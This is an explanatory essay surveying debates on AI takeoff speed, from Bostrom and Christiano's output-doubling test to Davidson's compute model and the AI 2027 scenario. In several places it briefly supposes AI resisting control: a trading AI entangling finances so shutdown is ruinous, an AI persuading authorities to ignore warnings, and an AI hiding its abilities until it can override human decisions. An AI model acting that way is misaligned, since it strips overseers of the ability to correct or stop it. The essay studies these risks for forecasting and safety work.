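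Bostrom's case rests partly on the possibility that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might drop just as AI reaches human level. He imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed. Within a few weeks, it could master everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. Extra hardware could also help. A million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on one personal computer, though not for one that already needs a supercomputer.

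In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one reader asked why a system that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers would probably have bought cheap hardware earlier, too. Another participant suggested that less capable systems might be unable to read usefully, but conceded that the sudden arrival of this ability would then need an explanation. The first objection seems stronger because it assumes only that developers use helpful resources as soon as they become available. Even if some of these resources were left over, a system could benefit from reading the existing books only once.

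Bostrom also suggests that one missing insight might delay human-level AI for a long time, so that finding it would take a system from below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow but steady progress and the complexity of human intelligence. Bostrom claimed only that this could happen in some situations, and the history of the field makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

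Bostrom expected optimization power to grow as money and researchers poured into a promising project, until the AI could take over most of the work. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* replied that many projects attract more effort without ever contributing as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does. Bostrom's chapter doesn't estimate how much the effort would grow or how capable the AI would have to be to take over. Without those estimates, it's hard to tell AI apart from any other technology that suddenly becomes popular.

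### Whether strong superintelligence is the right end point

Measuring a takeoff up to strong superintelligence may overstate how long people have to respond. An AI might be able to prevent anyone from deploying a competitor long before it vastly exceeded the combined intellect of humanity. In Bostrom's one-year example, if the leading system could do this at the crossover, the winner would be settled after nine months, three months before the takeoff ended.

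Such a system might not need general intelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* imagines a stock-trading AI that has arranged its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful financial firms. The AI would be far below strong superintelligence, and its takeoff might not have started by Bostrom's definition, but people might already be unable to stop it.

Two rival systems could also both pass Bostrom's end point without either being able to defeat the other, because he defines that point by comparison with humanity in 2014. Strong superintelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage.

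Measuring takeoff up to the point when one system could block all others would come closer to what worried Bostrom, but it would be harder to do. That point depends on how strong the rivals are and how well people have defended themselves, so nobody could set it in advance as a fixed level of one system's ability.

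## Doublings of world output (Christiano, 2018)

Christiano based his test of takeoff speed on world output, which economists estimate every year, whereas nobody could identify the day on which an AI passed the combined intellect of humanity. In *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from February 2018, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. Takeoff is slow if this happens, and fast if the first one-year doubling starts without an earlier four-year doubling. He expected the same pattern on other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

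Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. In 2021, Christiano put actual growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output about every twenty years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth about five times as fast.

The prediction requires the four-year interval to end before the one-year interval begins. Without this condition, it would hold whenever output never falls, because every one-year doubling lies inside some four-year interval in which output at least doubles. One reader at first took the prediction to be true by definition for this reason.

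Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both described how long an AI's rise in ability would last. Christiano's test concerns only the order of two economic events. It has no starting point in AI ability and doesn't measure how long the takeoff lasts. If world output grew by 19% a year for four years, roughly doubling, and then doubled again in the fifth, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, but Bostrom would call a five-year takeoff moderate. Another reader complained that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, whereas in Christiano's essay people would have only a few years to respond.

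### Why worse AI should come first

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. AI that makes output grow by, say, 50% a year should therefore come before AI that makes it grow by 100%. He thought the gap was likely to be years, not months or decades. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly, where most people were probably already alarmed. He believed that his opponents disagreed with him mainly about this earlier period, because they pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

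Investors' incentives point the same way. Christiano argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else would have had reason to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they could make enormous profits in the meantime.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to FOOM in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. If one system could FOOM in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, years before, and would have gone first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, not when it could double its ability every ten seconds. AI might double the speed of the whole field of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. The intervals shrink, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Christiano expected progress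 to become extremely fast, but he also expected people to see it coming.

The best counterargument Christiano knew came from the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, yet only humans build technology. If the AI that comes just before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will do little for the economy, and takeoff will be fast. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. He expected them to find general problem-solving ability early if it was valuable, and to accept a slow or expensive system to get it. He added that the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a real chimpanzee.

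Christiano gave similar answers to other arguments. He expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. He also expected a gradual change in how long AI takes to put to use, from a long time for the AI of 2018, to an intermediate time, to perhaps very little for powerful AI. He saw no reason why AGI should depend on one missing insight, since earlier progress in AI had depended relatively little on such insights. He thought this general pattern of gradual improvement had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

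The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, because a slightly worse machine is sometimes useless. Even if both are right, they don't show that the earlier AI will arrive years before the more capable one, or that the economy will have time to double. That depends on how quickly AI's contribution to the economy grows.

### How fast AI's output can grow

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until AI is about to transform the world. Output can therefore take off suddenly even if AI develops gradually.

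Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose that people produce 1 unit a year and that AI produces a, which grows g-fold every year. Total output is then 1 + a, and a year later it is 1 + ga. It doubles over that year if

1 + ga = 2(1 + a), so a = 1/(g − 2).

If g is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year. For a slow takeoff, output must also have doubled over the previous four years, while AI's share of it rose from a/g⁴ to a:

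1 + a ≥ 2(1 + a/g⁴).

Putting in the value of a gives 3 − g ≥ 2/g⁴, which holds as long as g is no more than about 2.97.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 2.9-fold | 1.11 | 2.08-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | fast, barely |
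| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | fast |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | fast |

Christiano put the boundary at a tripling and counted a tripling itself as slow, because human output would also grow. If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to a factor of about 3.2.

Every path in the table is a smooth exponential. The path with tenfold growth counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because total output rises by an average of only 3% a year over the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. For most of that time, the annual output figures would look normal, even though the AI sector was growing at a constant rate throughout.

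Christiano thought that AI output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote this reply, so the simple model would predict a fast takeoff. But he expected AI and people to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, as they clearly did at the time. AI would then start raising output earlier, and the rise would take longer. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this effect, the difference between AI that can do short tasks and AI that can do long ones, would make takeoff indisputably slow. Another participant thought the effect was small enough to ignore, but said that a slow takeoff was likely if he was wrong about this.

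The result also depends on how one values research. Measured output rises earlier if an AI's work on improving AI is valued highly as it happens than if only finished products count. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some plausible ways of measuring output and slow on others. He suggested imagining alien accountants who, unlike real statistical offices, value everything on Earth by its future benefits. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by the aliens' figures.

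Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, gave a fast takeoff by his test a probability of about 30% when he published it. Alexander reported the figure as about one in three in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his reply on LessWrong, Christiano raised it to 40–50%, but he had not moved closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a fast takeoff. He now put almost all of that probability on paths close to the boundary, and gave less than 10% to the kind of abrupt change that some of Yudkowsky's allies expected.

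### Has output ever accelerated this sharply?

Kokotajlo and AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. They used estimates from Wikipedia, mostly from a data set by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

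The second case coincides roughly with the beginning of agriculture, and the evidence for it is thin. Estimates from before 10,000 BC are so sparse that the researchers had to extrapolate. At the latest growth rate on record before that date, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. A third candidate, the doubling in the three centuries after 1300, did not qualify because output had already doubled within a period four times as long, the 1,200 years ending in AD 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later rise was a recovery.

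The industrial revolution, which isn't on the list, was a slow takeoff by these figures. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be something like the industrial revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

Christiano had meant to set the threshold beyond any plausible historical precedent. When someone told him about the two cases, he said he thought he had been wrong about that, though he doubted the numbers and expected later revisions to make the accelerations look more gradual. The estimates for early history seem to combine population figures with the assumption that output per person hardly changed, so the two cases are mainly evidence that population growth sped up. They do show that a takeoff could be fast by this test and still have a historical precedent. But two cases with such poor data are weak evidence of how likely a fast takeoff is.

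### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued about it with Christiano for several hours. He was willing to accept the essay's test. He wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system within a few days counts as a one-year doubling, then no four-year doubling will come first, and he thought there were many separate reasons for this. But he rejected Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no year of 3,000% growth, until everyone died within a few seconds.

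Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist first, but not that it would have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile was almost able to. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of those flew 80% slower. He thought chimpanzees had at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have and less than 10% of their effect on the environment. Christiano had explained the difference between chimpanzees and humans by what evolution selects for. Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for engineering, either. Brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. He concluded that some small change to a mind must make it far more general, and that AI developers might come across it too.

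His other main objection was that regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. In 2021, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining delay came from the approval process. He argued that better AI wouldn't remove that delay until it was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy. Governments could also raise output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they didn't care enough to do so, and he expected them to ban AI that built houses as well. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely every country would forbid this.

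Yudkowsky also doubted that the most important line of research would already have attracted the most money. Christiano expected an industry with trillions of dollars behind it, in which nobody could easily get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could still be an odd prototype at the edge of such an industry. Many companies were investing billions in better software, but only DeepMind's small team had the resources and the intention to build something like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total investment in AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

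Their conversation also shows how differently they thought about progress. Christiano wanted to talk about the point at which AI doubles the overall speed of AI research. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure that and what the vertical axis of the graph would be. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all the research on AI, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world and "hence doesn't happen".

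Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that could be tested in advance. He argued that if a system could end the world without warning, some product worth $100 billion a year should also appear without warning. Yudkowsky again blamed regulation for the lack of such products, and Christiano concluded that they disagreed very little about what would happen before a catastrophe. They found one partial disagreement, about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that his model allowed this, but that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's view better than his own. They later agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

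Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress in a technology doesn't guarantee smooth effects, and they expose a real weakness in Christiano's argument. They don't show that AI will go from useful to overwhelming in hours. His argument about regulation is also a stronger objection to Christiano's test than to slow takeoff. If laws keep AI out of most industries for thirty years while it steadily improves, and the restrictions then collapse, output may double in one year without warning. The test would classify that as a fast takeoff, even though the AI took three decades to develop.

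### Kokotajlo's case against output as a yardstick

Kokotajlo made a more general criticism in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come years before or after world output speeds up.

He gave several reasons why it might come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but it could still direct a political faction. An AI with bad aims wouldn't have to seize power, only persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the small group of people warning about it. Rival superpowers might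 also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, so output wouldn't rise even though the AI could have raised it.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output didn't accelerate much until around 1850. A commenter replied that Europe's economy was unusual well before 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, compared with about 0.08% for the world over the previous two thousand years. Kokotajlo eventually agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also accepted that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output.

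He proposed to define a slow takeoff by what the period before the point of no return is like. Takeoff is slower to the extent that small AI failures come before catastrophic ones, that the AI systems differ from one another, that many people are worried, that progress is spread across many projects, and that the world has already become strange. Two invented scenarios show how this can conflict with Christiano's test:

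- New technologies take years to spread. AI has many profitable uses and everyone is alarmed about it, but output has hardly moved when research suddenly accelerates. Growth then goes from 3% a year to 300%. This is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's.
- A government and a leading company take over the country's major computing centers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It neutralizes its opponents soon afterward, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is fast by Kokotajlo's definition and slow by Christiano's.

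Kokotajlo admitted that his definition has no precise criteria, but he preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable for someone planning how to make AI safe, but his definition hardly measures speed. A six-month takeoff could meet all five conditions if people were well prepared, and a ten-year one could fail most of them. He later agreed with a commenter that the list was incomplete. He also thought AI companies' share prices would be a significantly better indicator than world output, though still not a great one.

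A reader of Christiano's definition pointed out another weakness of measured output. Statisticians compare output across years by pricing a collection of goods. Suppose the collection costs $100, and $50 of that is for goods AI can make cheaper. If those goods become ten times cheaper, the whole collection costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much as before. If they become ten thousand times cheaper, the collection costs just over $50, and the same money buys about twice as much as before. The second improvement is a thousand times larger, but it adds only about 10% to measured output. Unless statisticians change the collection, the goods AI can't make cheaper limit how fast output appears to grow.

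### How short forecasts became fast ones

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff that comes sooner is less likely to count as slow. A slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and output grows by only about 3% a year before AI matters much. If the first one-year doubling begins three years from now, any earlier four-year interval includes at least one year of ordinary growth, so output would have to grow by an average of about 25% a year for the next three years for takeoff to be slow. The required average is 37% if the one-year doubling begins in two years, and 83% if it begins in one year.

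Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and a doubling of output within a year soon afterward, therefore almost has to predict a fast takeoff, whether AI gets there through hundreds of small improvements or one sudden leap. Christiano recognized how much his own prediction depended on having enough time. In the 2021 discussion, he said it would have been wrong if AI had utterly transformed the world by 2025, because some of its underlying assumptions would have failed. He later suggested that people found slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly because they couldn't picture transformative AI arriving in the 2030s, which he considered most likely, instead of the 2020s.

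"Fast" thus came to include forecasts that Yudkowsky would not have called fast in 2008. Arnold complained that people said "slow" when they meant smooth. The confusion here is the reverse, because people call a smooth path "fast" when it is short.

Both usages appeared in discussions in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming. The pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes quoted Christiano's definition and told other people in the field that it was time they learned what "takeoff speeds" meant. Teortaxes wrote that, by that definition, takeoff was slow and its early stages had already begun.

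Kokotajlo used the same definition but predicted a fast takeoff, with output doubling in a year or less once superintelligence existed. Takeoff could be slow only if weaker systems spread through the economy early enough to double output first, and he thought superintelligence was just a few years away. Even if he and Teortaxes agreed about what o3 could do, they drew different conclusions from recent progress. Teortaxes took it as the start of a slow takeoff, while Kokotajlo thought it made a fast one more likely because it left less time for weaker systems to spread.

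A third commenter thought the case was almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Using Nvidia's market value as a very loose proxy for the wealth AI was creating, the commenter estimated that takeoff would be slow if that value kept doubling or tripling every year and fast if it quadrupled. This threshold is close to the one in Christiano's substitution model, though the commenter warned that the proxy was certainly wrong and the arithmetic probably was too. The commenter also suspected that a fast takeoff of the older kind would never appear in the output figures, because the figures would be obsolete before anyone had collected them.

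## From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (Davidson, 2023)

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI would be able to do. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He considered using growth in output instead, for example from 5% a year to 30%, but output only reflects what AI has already done in the economy, and bottlenecks could hold it back even while AI's abilities grew explosively.

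Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes working out what is wrong with the pipes but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from giving the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

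World output was about $100 trillion a year at the time, and about half of it paid for labor. AI that did 20% of that work would add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI onward, which is roughly where Davidson's period ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the bigger disagreement was about how quickly AI would get from hugely useful to human level.

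### The loop

Davidson's model follows effective compute, the computation that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run at any given time,

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

An AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks, and its work on those tasks then raises all three factors. AI increases output, which leaves more money to spend on training. It also speeds up chip design, so each dollar buys more computation, and it speeds up research on algorithms. The next AI is therefore more capable and takes over more tasks. Davidson also assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could do about 6% of tasks, and would then increase their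 spending much faster.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. Human researchers can then spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI keeps pace on its half, research goes twice as fast. More AIs would speed it up further, but only up to a point, because people would still have to do their half. If h is the share of tasks left to people, Davidson's best guess was that research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/h and at most 1/h³. With half the tasks automated, the factor is between 2 and 8.

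The lower figure is enough to show how the loop shortens a takeoff. Let h fall steadily from 0.8, the starting point, to 0. At a speed of one unit a year this takes 0.8 years. If AI's help raises the speed to 1/h, it takes

0.8²/2 = 0.32 years,

which is 2.5 times shorter. Davidson found almost the same ratio in his full model. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted about 12 years if AI didn't help and about 5 if it did.

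### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, the time needed to cross this gap is

years = log(10,000) / log(g).

Going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks would take 5.7 years if growth were fivefold a year, 3 years if it were 22-fold, and 2 years if it were a hundredfold. Davidson expected growth during takeoff to be more than fivefold a year, and thought it could be a hundredfold. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he put growth over the previous decade at about tenfold a year, a rate at which it would take four years.

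The slides also show how much the length of a continuous takeoff depends on the inputs. A gap of about 3,000-fold and growth of about 20-fold a year give a takeoff of just under three years. With a tenfold gap and hundredfold annual growth, takeoff lasts six months. With a hundred-million-fold gap and roughly threefold annual growth, it lasts sixteen years.

The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the gap roughly 100,000 times. He got a much smaller estimate from human brains. A 10% bigger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as big would gain about 120 if the pattern held that far, which suggests a gap of 10 to 100 times.

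There is also good reason to expect a large gap, because machines can be excellent at some tasks and useless at others. Davidson pointed out that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that don't come close to automating the rest. AI might automate its first 20% with similarly limited methods. He thought a gap anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible, so the three-year figure is an informed guess.

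### How likely each length was

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and got a median takeoff of 2.9 years. He then adjusted the results by eye. He raised the probability of a very short takeoff, because AI might improve in jumps that the model leaves out, and otherwise made takeoff somewhat longer to allow for practical delays. His probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, were:

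| Takeoff lasts less than | From 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | From 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Both columns describe the same expected future. Davidson thought AI research would be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because it involves a lot of code and little physical work, and because researchers know their own jobs best. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research. Takeoff therefore starts earlier and looks longer when it is measured by AI research tasks.

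Davidson gave about a 3% chance to a takeoff of five weeks or less, measured across the whole economy. So he thought a takeoff as quick as Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" was possible but very unlikely.

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at AGI, but he expected superintelligence less than a year later. One of his rough calculations shows why. If 20,000 researchers need two years to double the efficiency of algorithms, that doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If the next doubling after AGI is a hundred times harder, it takes 4 million years of work. A developer that could run 100 million AGIs in parallel would finish it in about two weeks. Davidson's own figure was about a month.

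Davidson thus expected a takeoff of several years to lead straight into a much shorter one. The time he expected it to take to reach superintelligence is three or four years if measured from when AI can do 20% of tasks, but months if measured from AGI, which is roughly where Bostrom starts.

### Ability and impact

Writing about Davidson's report in 2023, Alexander admitted that he had been wrong to call this kind of gradual process a "slow takeoff". He compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away, but still very steep. Davidson agreed with Christiano that takeoff would probably be continuous, but disagreed that this made it slow. He avoided the dispute over labels by forecasting how many years takeoff would last.

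Davidson also distinguished a capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, the rise in its effect on the world. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. He thought people would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%, if AI did what they wanted. Deployment would be slower because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers would try to block AI that threatened their jobs, and people would hesitate to let it run a government even with good evidence that it was safe.

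But AI's impact could also rise more suddenly than its ability. A company might keep its best AI for its own research and release it only when it was far better than people. An AI with aims of its own might hold back until it could ignore human decisions about where to use it. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity.

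Christiano's test measures AI's effect on economic output, whereas Davidson's main forecast is about what AI is able to do. Two people could agree about everything that will happen, yet one could report a ten-year takeoff and the other a three-year takeoff. Ability is the better guide for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because the danger doesn't depend on whether companies are using that ability yet.

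### Which 2023 inputs have changed

Some of the model's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's median estimate was that training an AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he knew of. With that estimate, the model's median date for full automation was 2043. He acknowledged that others had much lower estimates and reran the model with a median of about 10³¹. The median date became 2033, and he raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from 25% to 40%.

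Kokotajlo entered an even lower value, 3 × 10²⁹. After two further changes, the model projected that AI would do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway growth in mid-2028. That was close to what he already expected. The exercise shows how much the model's dates depend on an input that nobody could measure.

AI spending has risen sooner than Davidson assumed. According to Alexander, Davidson expected the "wake-up" in about 2034, which Alexander already thought was much too late in 2023. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that leading AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Earlier spending brings AGI closer but leaves less room for spending to jump during the takeoff, and many of Davidson's shortest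 scenarios relied on such a jump.

He had also assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for AGI would double only every 2.5 years. He called this conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one or two years. In his argument that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year, he used a doubling time of about one year. A shorter doubling time throughout would have shortened both the wait for AGI and the takeoff.

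The estimate of diminishing returns has held up better. In the 2023 model, each doubling of cumulative research led to about 1.25 doublings in algorithmic efficiency. To be cautious, Davidson had set this number at half of what the data suggested. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a similar quantity in three areas of AI research. Any value above 1 means that progress speeds up once AI does all the research, provided nothing else limits it.

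### Years of progress in one year

Davidson put the chance at about 65% that AGIs would, for a while, improve software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He later joined the research organization Forethought and made this possibility his main subject. Forethought calls it a "software intelligence explosion" in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025, which starts from AI that can do all AI research and examines how far better software alone can take it.

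In August 2025, Davidson estimated the speed of a software intelligence explosion in a new unit, years of normal progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Normal progress comes partly from buying more chips, so better software alone would have to match the usual gains from software and chips combined. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and ten years is ten-billionfold.

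Forecasters can use this unit without choosing an end point, such as the arrival of superintelligence. The AI 2027 forecast relies on a similar comparison with the normal pace of progress. But people can't work out from "ten years in one" how capable AI will become unless they know what ten ordinary years would have brought. Two forecasters could agree on that rate and still disagree about whether the result is superintelligence.

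A reader of the August paper complained that it didn't stress enough how crude its estimates were. The paper's equations are simple, but it uses about forty pages and a large set of simulations to choose the numbers that go into them. The complaint seems fair, because nobody has seen AI do all of AI research, so the 60% and 20% can only be judgments about how far existing trends will continue.

### Would experiments hold it back?

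The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run a limited number of experiments, even if it has millions of brilliant AI researchers. As the easy ideas run out, each new one may need more experiments, which would slow progress.

Economists have a standard formula for this situation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote to answer the objection, applies it to AI research. Let K be computing power and L be research labor, and set both to 1 today. The pace of progress is then

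pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labor there is.

| ρ | Maximum pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no maximum |

The research institute Epoch had cited a study of American manufacturing in which ρ is about −0.4. If AI research works the same way, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make it only about six times as fast. In 2023, Davidson's best guess for a related quantity, how well one task can replace another, was −0.5. By 2025 he thought ρ for AI research was most likely between −0.2 and 0.

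He gave several reasons for the change. The factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labor to machines changed by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. And manufacturers have no equivalent of running the same experiment on a smaller scale.

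Davidson's best reply is that the number of experiments limits research, rather than the number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the chips it has. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replied that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

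Another reader objected that the formula sets labor and computing power to 1 today, as if the two were in balance, even though computing power has been growing much faster than the number of researchers. If only one slow researcher worked on AI, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up his work only about sixfold, which is absurd. If AI research is already short of labor compared with computing power, the real maximum is higher than the table suggests.

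Davidson still took the objection seriously. He estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck. At the normal rate of tenfold a year, that increase would take five years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the objection on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted from researchers to computing power. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can largely make up for a lack of computing power, and if it is below 1, it can't.

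Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing at 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would allow an intelligence explosion. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, when they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they considered fairly implausible.

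The data can't show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so their analysis can't test Davidson's claim that the number fell while progress continued. They also warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

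Newer models haven't settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, running AI researchers and training as three separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only whether AI labor can replace human labor, and leaves bottlenecks in experiments and training to later work. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows how well small experiments predict what will work in the largest models.

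Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no bottleneck appears and returns to research stay at the levels they cite. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. But a large training run can now take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to make training much shorter or keep improving a model they had already trained, and it is unclear how far either method can go.

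## About a year of automated research in one company (AI 2027 and its revisions)

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously within a year. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. During 2027, its AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The team, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, called this speed roughly its median guess. It thought the change could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, or anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later.

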